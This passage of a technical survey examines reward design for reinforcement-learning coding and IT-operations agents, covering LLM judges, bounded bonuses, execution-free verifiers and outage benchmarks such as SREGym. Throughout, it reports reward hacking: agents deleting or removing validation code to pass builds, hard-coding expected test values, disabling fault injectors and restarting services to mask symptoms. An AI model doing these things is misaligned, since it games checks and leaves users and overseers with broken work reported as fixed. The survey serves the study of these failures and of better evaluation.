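When an attempt has a negative advantage, the program reverses the weights so that the worst steps receive the most blame. It replaces each weight w with 2 − w, sets a minimum of 0.1, and rescales the results to keep the same total. The steps in the example would then have weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

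The scores are not part of R, so they cannot change how attempts rank against each other. If the program added them to the reward, an agent could raise its total by taking steps the judge likes, even if they didn't lead to a repair. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models exploited step rewards in this way.

Keeping the step scores out of the reward also limits their effect. They have no effect when all eight attempts earn the same reward, and they cannot turn a deletion's positive advantage negative, although a low score for the deleting step would weaken its reinforcement. Attempts that do not compile receive no step scores.

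The model trained with step scores reached an accuracy of 0.530 and averaged 17.0 steps per attempt, compared with 0.480 and 23.5 steps for the model that continued under the layered reward alone. It solved 36 test tasks that the other model did not, and failed 16 that the other solved. Chance differences between tasks would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time, though this does not rule out luck in the two training runs. Attempts were shorter partly because the scoring instructions penalise looking at the same file repeatedly.

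Shorter attempts are not necessarily better. The researchers also trained the agent to imitate a copy of itself that was given a written hint based on the reference repair. In one version of this training, attempts shrank to about 12 steps because the agent learned to declare the repair finished too early, and accuracy fell to about 0.35.

### The same judge in training and testing

According to the appendix, Kimi-K2.5 also judged whether repairs were correct on the test tasks, using the same instructions as in training. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the policy learning to produce incorrect repairs that this judge accepts.

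Li and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts better than CCrepairBench did. They took 100 compiled repairs from each of four trained models, half accepted and half rejected by the judge, and had people assess them without knowing the verdicts. The people agreed with 88% of the acceptances and 92% of the rejections. The judge was wrong about 5 of the 50 repairs it accepted from the model trained with step scores and 6 of the 50 from the model trained without them, so there is no sign that step scores trained the model to exploit the judge's errors.

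Applying the overall error rates to both models' test results gives true accuracies of about 50% with step scores and 45% without. The researchers' correction gives 51.7% and 45.5%, but it treats the checked repairs as a random sample, even though the researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Most of the five-point gain remains under both corrections. The larger gain, from 0.385 to 0.535, is less certain because the human check did not include the untrained model.

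### Keeping infrastructure failures out of the comparison

Li and colleagues exclude an attempt from the update if the infrastructure caused its failure, for example when a container did not start. According to their appendix, the attempt still counts as 0 in the group's mean and standard deviation, which keeps the group size at eight. The excluded attempt does not affect the policy directly, but it changes the advantages of the other attempts.

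In the first group of eight, suppose that two of the three attempts that did not compile were really infrastructure failures. Counting them as zeros gives a deletion an advantage of +0.16, as before. Removing them leaves one compile failure, three deletions and two genuine fixes, and the deletion's advantage becomes −0.24. Counting the two infrastructure failures as zeros therefore lowers the group mean enough that training encourages deletion instead of discouraging it.

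Pu and colleagues avoid this by removing such attempts before they compute the mean and standard deviation. When a task's container fails to start, *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes training agents to repair repositories, likewise excludes the task from both the rewards and the update. Giving the missing attempts the average reward of the others would keep the mean but shrink the standard deviation, which inflates the other attempts' advantages, as *iCoder-27B* (2026) explains. In the example, the advantage of a genuine fix would rise from +1.21 to +1.40 even though the fix is no better.

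Deciding which failures to excuse is harder, because an agent can itself cause a timeout or use up the memory. Pu and colleagues excuse an attempt only if the server labels the failure as a server fault, and they score an infinite loop written by the agent as 0. They acknowledge that these labels are sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues also excuse attempts that exceed the model's context limit, so an agent is not directly penalised for filling its context with needless output. They penalise only the final step if an agent repeats itself endlessly or calls more than five tools at once.

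Some evidence suggests that reliable infrastructure matters as much as the choice of reward. Before Pu and colleagues stabilised their servers, training runs levelled off at about 47% on AppWorld. Comparable runs afterwards reached 73–74%, but Pu and colleagues cannot say how much of the gain came from removing false zeros. Li and colleagues found in preliminary runs that switching off any one of their protections often made training collapse, but they give no figures.

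### Repairing builds at LinkedIn

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attempt, at LinkedIn, to train agents on real failed builds. The team collected about 1,000 problems in several programming languages. Most of the errors involved dependencies, the outside packages a program needs. In the company's full repair system, an attempt earns 1 if the build succeeds and a judge approves the change, and 0 otherwise. The judge checks that the agent has not reduced test coverage.

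Each run of the full system took about four hours, so the researchers built a simpler one for reinforcement learning, with the judge switched off, and inspected some of the repairs by hand. After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B's success rate on the test problems had risen from 17% to 24%. When they extended training to 3,000 steps, success reached 65%, but the agent did this by removing validation code. The judge was meant to catch similar behavior, and the researchers suggest judges as a remedy. They did not train with the judge switched on, so it is unknown whether it would have worked.

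Real builds also made the automated check unreliable. When the researchers rebuilt past fixes, 40% no longer worked, partly because dependencies had changed. Pinning dependency versions and turning off automatic updates made about a fifth of these work again. The trained agent learned to rerun failed builds, which is sensible when the same code can pass on a second try. Attempts that ran out of time still counted as failures, whatever the cause.

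The improvement did not carry over to the full system, where the agent might face several errors in turn and receive new suggestions for each. There, the model trained by reinforcement learning did only slightly better than the original Qwen3-32B. A version trained only to imitate successful repairs from the full system solved 12.3% of the problems there, close to the 15.1% of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1, but did not improve in the simple system. Reinforcement learning had started from a model trained by imitation, so training in the simple system may have undone some of what the model had learned about the full one.

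## Repository bugs: tests decide success and a judge compares attempts

Tests give stronger evidence of a real fix than the successful build that earned half the reward in Li and colleagues' work, because they run the code and check whether it behaves as the developers expected. In October 2026 Wu and colleagues, including researchers at Pennsylvania State University and Microsoft, published Behavioral Self-Rewarding, a training method in which tests alone decide whether an attempt succeeded. A judge then compares attempts that had the same test result, and it can never rank a failing attempt above a passing one. The policy itself acts as the judge, so the method needs no second model.

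### From comparisons to a bonus

The policy attempts each task eight times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The training program separates the passes from the failures and prepares a shortened record of each attempt, with all the actions kept, the policy's written reasoning removed and long tool outputs trimmed.

The policy then judges pairs of attempts that have the same test result. For each pair, it reads the records of both attempts, the task and the developers' reference repair, which it never sees while attempting the task. It names the better attempt and marks the preference as slight, clear or strong. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, but the program schedules only 20 comparisons, as in a Swiss chess tournament, where players mostly meet opponents with similar scores.

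The judge's rubric depends on the test result. If both attempts pass, the judge assesses whether each patch fixed the root cause or only the symptoms, and whether the agent worked efficiently and avoided risky edits. If both fail, the judge assesses which attempt came closer to the real bug, gathered more useful evidence and failed in a way that would be easier to recover from.

A Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games, turns these verdicts into a score s for each attempt:

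P(i is preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Two attempts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning their comparison, and an attempt that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. The program finds the scores that best fit all the verdicts, counting a strong preference three times as much as a slight one.

Next, the program subtracts the average score of the passes or failures being ranked and divides by their standard deviation, which gives z. It ignores attempts whose z lies within 0.5 of zero, since such small differences may be noise. For the others it computes

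u = sign(z) × tanh((|z| − 0.5) / 0.5)

The tanh function levels off at 1, so an extreme score gains little over a high one. The program then subtracts the average u of these remaining attempts and divides by the largest absolute value, which gives each attempt a number q between −1 and 1. The final reward is

R = test result + a × q

where a is the bonus size, a_fail for failures and a_pass for passes.

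As a side effect, the subtraction removes the bonus when only one attempt lies outside the ignored range, because that attempt's u equals the average. If one failed attempt clearly beat seven equally poor ones, its z would be about 2.5 and the others' would be −0.35, so all eight would earn 0. This is probably rare, because the judge must pick a winner in every comparison and so tends to spread out the scores even when attempts are equally good.

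### Why every pass stays above every failure

Since q lies between −1 and 1, a passing attempt earns at least 1 − a_pass and a failing one at most a_fail. The worst possible pass therefore beats the best possible failure if

1 − a_pass > a_fail, or equivalently a_fail + a_pass < 1

If both bonus sizes were 0.6, a failure could earn 0.6 and a pass as little as 0.4. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues set a_fail to 0.15 and a_pass to 0, so failures earn between −0.15 and 0.15 and every pass earns 1.

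Suppose all eight attempts fail. The judge clearly prefers one, clearly dislikes another and gives the remaining six scores near the average. Those six earn 0, and the other two earn 0.15 and −0.15. In a second group, four attempts pass and four fail, and the judge ranks the failures in the same way. Wu and colleagues compute an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other seven:

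| Group | Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight fail | Best failure | 0.15 | +0.17 |
| | Six middling failures | 0 | 0 |
| | Worst failure | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Four pass, four fail | Each pass | 1 | +0.57 |
| | Best failure | 0.15 | −0.40 |
| | Two middling failures | 0 | −0.57 |
| | Worst failure | −0.15 | −0.74 |

With the tests alone, the policy would have learned nothing from the first group. With the small bonus, it learns a little from that group's most promising failure, though much less than from a pass in the second group. The effect is this small only because Wu and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, the best failure in the first group would have an advantage of +2, twice that of a pass in an evenly split group.

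Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, use a similar bound. They train an agent to repair a bug and also to write a test that rejects wrong repairs. A correct repair adds 3.0 to the reward, and the other terms combined can vary it by at most 2.6. They caution that such a bound ranks correct repairs above wrong ones but does not determine whether each attempt's advantage is positive or negative. For example, the best attempt in the first group in the table failed the tests, but its advantage is positive, so training makes it more likely.

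The bound also limits the damage from a bad judge. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) had already confined a scoring model's influence to answers with the same check result, partly because the model ranked answers well in most groups but poorly in some.

### Results on three benchmarks

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on 4,578 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of bugs and other issues from open-source Python projects. They compared training on the tests alone with training that added the bonus. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three evaluation runs, with the standard deviation where they report it:

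| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified: tests only / with bonus | SWE-bench-Live Lite: tests only / with bonus | Terminal-Bench 2.1: tests only / with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0 ± 0.5 / 33.2 ± 1.4 | 7.1 ± 0.2 / 8.7 ± 0.9 | 7.1 / 7.9 |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1 ± 1.1 / 34.7 ± 1.0 | 6.3 ± 0.3 / 8.1 ± 1.0 | 6.7 / 8.2 |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4 ± 1.7 / 35.5 ± 0.8 | 7.7 ± 0.9 / 8.6 ± 0.5 | 4.9 / 5.6 |

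The bonus helped in all nine comparisons, but some of the gains are tiny. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 command-line tasks, the bonus added two to four successes in 267 attempts. The larger model's gain on SWE-bench Verified is smaller than the spread between evaluations of its baseline. That spread comes from evaluating the same trained model three times, so it leaves out differences between training runs. Each training run took six to eight days on at least 64 graphics processors, which makes repeats expensive.

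To test whether bonuses help simply by making identical rewards differ, the researchers gave failed attempts random bonuses of the same size. The 14B model then solved 30.9% of SWE-bench Verified after 270 steps, almost the same as with the tests alone. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three tries fell from 45.0% to 42.8%, while the judge's bonuses raised it to 46.6%. The improvement therefore seems to depend on which attempts the judge ranks higher.

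Extra computation probably doesn't explain the higher score either. The comparisons lengthened training by about 20%, so 270 steps with the bonus took roughly as long as 324 without it. The model trained for those 270 steps still scored slightly higher than the one trained for 400 steps with rewards from the tests alone.

The ablations, which change or remove one part of the method at a time, don't establish which version is best, because the differences in score are about as large as the spread between evaluations. The 14B model scored 33.2% with the bonus on failing attempts only, 32.0% with it on passing attempts only, and 33.1% with it on both. Removing the tanh step gave 32.6%, and removing the ignored range as well gave 32.0%. In preliminary experiments, asking the judge to rank the whole group at once or to grade each attempt separately brought no clear improvement.

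The judge's verdicts are far from reliable. Every ten training steps, the researchers had Kimi K2.5, the judge used by Li and colleagues, repeat 200 of the comparisons. Agreement between the two judges was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 in macro F1, where random guessing would give about 0.5, and it declined somewhat late in training. No humans checked the comparisons. None of the ablations removes the reference repair, so it is also unclear how much the judge depends on it. A 14B model that cannot fix a bug may still recognise which attempt edited the right function when it is shown the correct fix.

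### Shortcut fixes that pass the tests

The bound preserves the tests' mistakes along with their correct results. Suppose one attempt passes by hard-coding the expected test value, and seven honest attempts fail. The hard-coded attempt receives a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.00, while the best honest attempt receives 0.15 and +0.03.

The rubric for passing attempts includes a question about the root cause, so it could expose such a shortcut, but the main setting never uses it. With a_pass at 0.15, a shortcut might earn 0.85 and a genuine fix 1.15. If all eight attempts passed, the shortcut would have a negative advantage and training would discourage it. In a group with mostly failures, the shortcut would still have a large positive advantage.

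Wu and colleagues rejected bonuses for passing attempts because the bonuses required more comparisons without raising accuracy on SWE-bench Verified. But that benchmark also scores patches with tests, so the score would have stayed the same if training had replaced passing shortcuts with genuine fixes that also pass.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) provides some evidence on how often this matters. Rajan examined patches that had passed R2E-Gym's tests and that another team had used as training examples. A model wrote small programs that called the changed code with various inputs, and Rajan ran them on both the agent's patch and the developers' fix. Of 485 patches that differed in text from the developers' fix, 81 (16.7%) behaved differently in a case that the bug report describes. A model reviewed these 81 and judged 26 (5.4% of the 485) to be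 wrong fixes, while most of the others differed harmlessly or unclearly. One wrong patch set a browser cookie for every subdomain of a site, which the relevant option was meant to prevent.

The patches came from a different agent and only five repositories, so the rate in Wu and colleagues' training may be higher or lower. That agent was also not being rewarded for passing the tests, and reinforcement learning could make such fixes more common. Agents that actively exploit tests are a further problem, which the Qwen team's monitoring addresses.

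### A judge for the way an agent works

KAT-Coder-V2.5, which the Chinese video company Kuaishou released in July 2026, was also trained mainly on test results. According to KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), an attempt gets the core score only if it passes every test that exposed the bug and every test that already passed. Fixed rules then subtract points for problems such as malformed tool calls, repeated text and leftover debugging files.

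Failed attempts can earn partial credit for the share of tests they pass and for finding the relevant files. The file score combines the precision P and recall R of the agent's file search, as an F1 score would, but gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

If a bug involves two files, an agent that retrieves ten files including both scores 0.56, the same as an agent that retrieves one of the two and nothing else. Scoring with these rules doesn't require deciding which failure was more promising, as Wu and colleagues' judge does, but it can't detect a good diagnosis.

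For that, KwaiKAT uses a judge with a rubric based on manual analysis of failed attempts. The criteria cover how the agent diagnosed and reproduced the fault, how it verified the fix, and how sensibly it used its tools. For example, the judge looks for agents that never tried to reproduce the bug, or that ignored relevant existing tests after changing the code. An untrained model did not apply the rubric consistently, so the team trained one with reinforcement learning on attempts in which people had marked the violations. The judge's own reward was

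r = (true violations found / all true violations) − λ × false alarms

If people had marked no violations, the first term was 1. If they had marked two, and the judge reported one of them plus one that wasn't there, its reward was 0.5 − λ.

The penalty λ determines how readily the judge reports violations. With two true violations, reporting another suspected one adds 0.5 to the reward if it is real and subtracts λ if it is not. At a λ of 0.1, reporting would raise the expected reward whenever the judge thought the violation at least 17% likely to be real. At a λ of 0.5, the threshold would be 50%. KwaiKAT does not give the value of λ, so it is impossible to tell whether the reward favoured a judge that reports weak suspicions or one that reports only stronger ones.

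The report also gives no accuracy for the trained judge, no comparison with a model trained without it, and no weights for combining the judge's verdicts with the other rewards. Without the weights, readers can't check whether a messy attempt that passes the tests could score below a tidy one that fails. KAT-Coder-V2.5 solved 65.2% of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, but many other changes to the data and training could explain that score.

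Even an accurate judge of this kind would not show that a bug is fixed. An agent could reproduce the bug, run every relevant test and still submit a shortcut. KwaiKAT handles shortcuts separately. When it selects attempts for supervised learning, it removes passing attempts that rely on shortcuts or gives them less weight.

According to the report, faulty environment settings corrupted the test results in 6–7% of samples, in effect reversing the reward, until the team reduced the rate to below 1%.

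### Scoring patches without running tests

Running tests requires a working copy of each project with the right dependencies, and many changes come without tests. In *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) filtered changes from popular Python projects for suitable repair tasks and found that only 28% included tests. A judge that scores patches without running them could make the rest usable for training. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) calls such methods execution-free and warns that they can be less reliable than tests and may respond to a patch's style instead of its function.

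Xu and colleagues' judge, R4P, reads a bug report and four proposed patches and lists the patches it considers correct. It has no access to tests, a reference repair or the repository. During R4P's training, its reward was the fraction of the four verdicts it got right, so three correct verdicts earned 0.75.

Reading the patches together helps because models tend to accept too many wrong patches when they judge them one at a time. A subtle mistake in one patch is easier to notice when another handles the same line differently. On 1,340 patches, about half of them correct, R4P was right 72.2% of the time. Two much larger commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 71.5% and 72.7% on the same groups. The model R4P started from scored 61.9% on groups and 55.9% on single patches.

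The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B with R4P's verdicts as the only reward. The agent could search and edit code but not run it. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by ten percentage points to 26.2%, so a model can improve even when its judge is wrong about more than a quarter of patches. R4P took under a second to judge each patch, while the tests took 50 seconds on average. But R4P's parameters stay fixed while the agent trains, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that its verdicts may become less accurate as the agent changes.

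Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, combined a judge of this kind with tests. Their judge reads the whole attempt and the final patch, and the probability it assigns to the answer "yes, resolved" becomes a score between 0 and 1. The reward is

- 1 + score if the patch passes the tests,
- 0 + score if the agent finished but the patch fails,
- −0.5 + score if the agent did not finish.

A failed attempt can therefore tie with a passing one but never score higher. This is the limiting case of Wu and colleagues' bound, equivalent to bonuses of 0.5 for both passes and failures, and it gives the judge much more influence than a bonus of 0.15 would. After training with this reward, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% after training on the tests alone. Training on the judge's score alone brought faster progress at first but a weaker final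 result than training on both.

Shum and colleagues also found that a judge that is good at choosing patches can still produce scores that are bad for training a model. They compared two early judges that raised the success rate by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when used to pick the best of several attempts. Training on the first judge's scores went smoothly, but training on the second's collapsed. Training uses the score of every attempt, whereas picking the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest.

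The judges differed on two other measures. The first is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. The better judge reached 0.764 and the other 0.669. The second is calibration, which is how closely scores match actual success rates. For example, about 90% of attempts with a score of 0.9 should be correct. The average gap was 0.077 for the better judge and 0.210 for the other.

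The experiment compares only two judges, which differ on both measures, so it cannot show which measure matters. Calibration may matter less than Shum and colleagues suggest. If a judge scores every attempt 0.2 too high, the group average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. They also computed AUC over attempts at all 500 tasks together, so a judge could do well by recognising easy tasks, which doesn't help compare eight attempts at the same task. *Hybrid Reinforcement* measures AUC within each group instead. Its scoring model had a median of 0.92 but a mean of only 0.79, because it separated good attempts from bad ones poorly in some groups.

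In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a newer judge that examines the repository as well as the patch. A model reads the bug report, the reference repair and the proposed patch, then writes two to four questions, such as whether the change could break other code. Helper agents search the repository for answers without running any code, and the model then scores the patch. The judge's AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.81, compared with 0.76 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best general-purpose model they tried as a judge.

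Zeng and colleagues used these scores to train a 9-billion-parameter model, raising its score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 62.0%. Training a copy on real tests instead raised it to 62.4%. This near-tie is limited evidence that the judge works as well as tests, because the tests added only 1.8 points. Both gains were larger on a benchmark covering several programming languages, where training on tests raised the score from 47.7% to 51.3% and training on the judge's scores raised it to 50.0%.

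Developers trained all three execution-free judges on patches labelled by test results, and measured the judges' accuracy against test results too. A shortcut that passed the tests was labelled correct, so rejecting it would have lowered a judge's measured accuracy. Shum and colleagues argue that a large and varied training set lets a judge learn a more general idea of correctness despite some wrong labels. That is plausible when the wrong labels are scattered, but less so when the tests for many tasks miss the same kind of shortcut. Checking the argument would require patches that pass the tests but that people have found to be wrong.

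## Service outages: separate verdicts on the diagnosis and the recovery

An agent can often restore a failed service without fixing the cause of the failure. ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks, counts an outage as repaired when its alert clears. According to Clark and colleagues, a simple loop that keeps restarting components can "solve" 8 of its 18 repair problems, because the restarts clear the alert but leave the defect in place.

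A judge has less to read after an outage than after a bug fix, because instead of writing a patch, the agent sends commands to a live system, for example to restart a component or change a setting. In SREGym, the benchmark that Clark and colleagues published in May 2026, the agent must also write a diagnosis. A judge assesses the diagnosis, and an automated check tests whether the system has recovered.

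### How SREGym stages an outage

Each of SREGym's 90 problems runs an application on Kubernetes, software that starts, restarts and connects the many small services behind a website. Simulated users send requests, and a program then injects a fault, such as a wrong network port, a missing setting or a disk that returns read errors. The agent can read logs and performance data and run commands that change the system. In some runs the benchmark adds noise, which is brief, unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves.

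Clark and colleagues inject defects because some other benchmarks inject only symptoms. If a tool slows a service by dropping its network traffic, the only real remedy is to stop the tool. Agents in ITBench and in AIOpsLab, an earlier outage benchmark, could find the running fault injector and switch it off. SREGym hides its injectors from the agent.

The agent first submits its diagnosis and does not learn the verdict. It then works on the system until it declares the problem solved. Each problem has its own automated check, which tests whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again, for instance by measuring how many user requests succeed. A run is an end-to-end success only if the judge accepts the diagnosis and the recovery passes the check.

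### Nine questions about a diagnosis

Earlier benchmarks compared the agent's answer with fixed labels, such as the name of the faulty service. Clark and colleagues found that this often failed correct answers that did not match the label exactly. Their judge instead reads a description of the true cause alongside the agent's diagnosis and answers nine yes/no questions, three each on the fault's location, its nature and the scope of the failure. The score is

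S = (s_location + s_nature + s_scope) / 3

where each s is the share of "yes" answers in that group. A diagnosis passes with a score of at least 7/9, which means seven "yes" answers.

Suppose a social network's user service has its port set to 9999 instead of 9090. People cannot log in, and the posting service also fails because it has to look up authors in the user service. The agent writes that logins fail because the user service has the wrong network port.

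| Group | Question (shortened) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Does the diagnosis name the component where the fault began? | Yes |
| | Does it separate that component from those that failed as a result? | Yes |
| | Does it avoid naming a healthy component as the origin? | Yes |
| Nature | Does it identify what was wrong? | Yes |
| | Does it give concrete details, such as the wrong value? | No |
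| | Does it avoid blaming an unrelated type of fault? | Yes |
| Scope | Does it avoid blaming uninvolved components? | Yes |
| | Does it include every component involved or affected? | No, it omits the posting service |
| | Does it describe the impact correctly? | Yes |

The groups score 1, 2/3 and 2/3, so S is 7/9 and the diagnosis just passes.

Clark and colleagues set the pass mark so that a diagnosis fails if it misses a whole group of questions, since it can then get at most six "yes" answers. But all the questions count equally, so a diagnosis can pass without identifying the fault. If the agent wrote only that the user service was misconfigured and that logins and posting failed, it would lose the two questions about what was wrong and which value, but could still pass with a "yes" on the other seven. An agent that correctly identifies the port as the fault can fail if it omits the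 value, overlooks the posting service and blames one extra component. Requiring a "yes" on the questions about the component and the mechanism (what was wrong with it) would stop the vague diagnosis from passing.

### Success rates

Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for outages, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each attempted every problem three times. The table gives the results without noise:

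| Agent and model | Diagnosis accepted | Recovery accepted | Both | Recovery rate after an accepted diagnosis | Recovery rate after a rejected diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 83.6% | 54.1% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 89.2% | 61.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% |

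Noise lowered every agent's diagnosis rate by 2 to 11 percentage points. Agents tended to settle on the first anomaly they found, which could be the noise. Recovery rates barely changed, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, whose rate fell to 61.1%.

Newer agents do much better. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that an agent from Cognition reached 100% end-to-end success on SREGym. The chart is labelled SREGym-Lite, so the score may come from a smaller set of problems.

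### Recovery after a wrong diagnosis

Depending on the agent and whether there was noise, the system recovered in 22% to 62% of the runs in which the judge rejected the diagnosis. Without noise, these runs made up 16% to 32% of each agent's successful recoveries. These figures are not enough to conclude that the agents were masking symptoms, as the restart loop does in ITBench.

The judge's verdict applies to what the agent believed when it submitted the diagnosis. An agent that then changes the wrong setting and sees the failure continue can look again, find the real fault and remove it. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. It also inspected the system almost four times as often during repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis. But with Kimi K2.5, or with noise, Stratus made almost the same number of attempts whether its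 diagnosis was right or wrong.

An agent can also remove a fault without understanding it. Rolling a service back to its previous version undoes a bad change even if the agent doesn't know which line caused the problem. Some agents that seem to have fixed a fault without understanding it may have known the cause, because the checklist can reject a diagnosis that names the right fault.

SREGym's check also tests for the fault itself, so a repair that only masks the symptoms should fail. How well this works varies by problem. Some SREGym outages combine a bad application setting with a limit on processor time or memory. The limit produces no error messages, and agents almost never found it. They occasionally restored the service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the affected components. If the limit remained in place in those runs, the check passed a system that still had part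 of its fault.

To measure symptom-masking directly, researchers would have to inspect the system after each accepted recovery, or ask the agent for a second diagnosis once it had finished.

### Naming a fault and removing it

In the earlier systems for builds and repository bugs, the judge read the repair or a record of the agent's work. SREGym's judge reads only the diagnosis, so its approval is not evidence that the agent removed the fault. In about 17% of its runs without noise, for example, Codex gave an accepted diagnosis but failed to restore the system. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

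Requiring both verdicts does not close this gap. In the hotel-booking outage described earlier, an agent could correctly blame the timeout and retry settings but only cut off traffic for a while. If the check measured only the service's health, the run would count as an end-to-end success even though the settings had not changed.

Requiring both a correct diagnosis and a successful recovery also matters in training. Clark and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a next step for SREGym. If the reward were 1 for an end-to-end success and 0 otherwise, an agent that removed the fault after a poor first diagnosis would earn nothing, just like an agent that never found it. Separate rewards for diagnosis and recovery would distinguish the two agents, but they would also reward an agent for explaining a fault it didn't fix.

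### How reliable the diagnosis judge is

Clark and colleagues had one domain expert label 100 diagnoses and compared the labels with the verdicts of three models. They report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The default judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Chance agreement was about 50%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.90.

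| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and expert | 95% | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 and expert | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and expert | 85% | 0.70 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 0.94 |

A kappa of 0.90 is high, and comparing a diagnosis with a known cause is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar patch is correct. But with only 100 items, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. And because there was only one expert, we can't tell how often a second would have agreed with the first.

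In Clark and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the expert three times as often as Sonnet did on the same nine questions, which suggests that the choice of model matters. They conclude instead that verdicts depend mainly on the checklist and little on the model, because GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 agreed closely. That agreement suggests that these two models interpret the questions similarly to each other but differently from the expert.

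The choice of judge also affects the ranking of agents. Sonnet 4.6 powers Claude Code and one version of Stratus, the two agents with the highest end-to-end rates. If Sonnet judges its own diagnoses more leniently, both agents benefit. Claude Code's diagnosis rate is only 2.6 points above that of Codex, while Sonnet and GPT-5.4 disagree on 12% of diagnoses, so a different judge could reverse the order. Claude Code's 12-point lead in recovery is unaffected because recovery is scored without a judge. Reporting the judge's agreement with the expert separately for each agent would show whether it favours its own model.

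### Checking a diagnosis without a judge

Benchmark designers know which fault they injected, so a program can do more of the grading if the agent answers in a fixed format. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a list of components and fault types to choose from. This avoids most of the wording problems that led Clark and colleagues to use a judge, but the agent also learns from the list which kinds of fault to consider.

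The benchmark contains 754 faults. The researchers produced each one in a live system and recorded what the diagnostic tools would show, so every agent investigates the same incident. They also defined the findings an investigation needs to justify the answer, allowing for different routes. In one case, a ticket-booking system's payments fail because a database has become read-only. The agent should look up which services the payment service depends on, pick out the order service and find the rejected writes in its logs. A program checks the agent's tool calls to see whether it did.

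GPT-5 named the right component and fault type without gathering all the necessary evidence in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. SREGym's judge could not detect this because it reads only the conclusion. Some of these answers may be good guesses based on familiar failure patterns. Rewarding them in training would encourage guessing, which fails when an unfamiliar fault produces familiar symptoms.

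However, the agent cannot change anything in a recorded incident, so Cloud-OpsBench cannot test repairs. Clark and colleagues also argue that recordings leave out part of the skill being tested, since real systems change while an engineer investigates them.

### Checking that a recovery lasts

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, grade both the diagnosis and the repair by program. Their agents look after a live application for about 90 minutes while some 60 faults arrive and overlap. For each fault, the scoring program asks whether the agent linked it to an alert (a), named the responsible service and the faulty code or setting (b), and repaired it (c). Each answer is 1 or 0, and the fault earns

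(a + ab + abc) / 3

Because the scores are multiplied, a diagnosis counts only if the agent also linked the alert, and a repair counts only if both earlier steps succeeded. The final score is the average over all faults, times 100. The program halves it if the agent attempted a forbidden operation.

To count as a repair, an action must clear the symptom and keep it from returning until the benchmark removes the fault. If no symptom appeared, the program checks that the faulty code or setting has been corrected. In the paper's worked example, an agent gets no credit for restarting a service because the symptom clears and then returns. This rule would deny credit to many restarts of the kind that work in ITBench. But each fault lasts only four to twelve minutes, so restarting a service that leaks memory slowly could keep it healthy for the rest of that time and count as a repair.

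The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. This is partly due to the time limit, since agents act only once every two minutes. In one case, Claude Code reached the right remedy, a rollback, only after three failed attempts. By then the fault was due to disappear in two minutes, and the rollback took effect too late.

The agent with the 2.4% repair rate was a script that uses no language model and matches each type of alert to a fixed action, such as a rollback or a restart. None of its repairs earned credit in the combined score, because it never both linked and located a fault that it repaired. A script can therefore sometimes remove a fault's effects without diagnosing it correctly, which supports the innocent explanation for some of SREGym's recoveries after wrong diagnoses.

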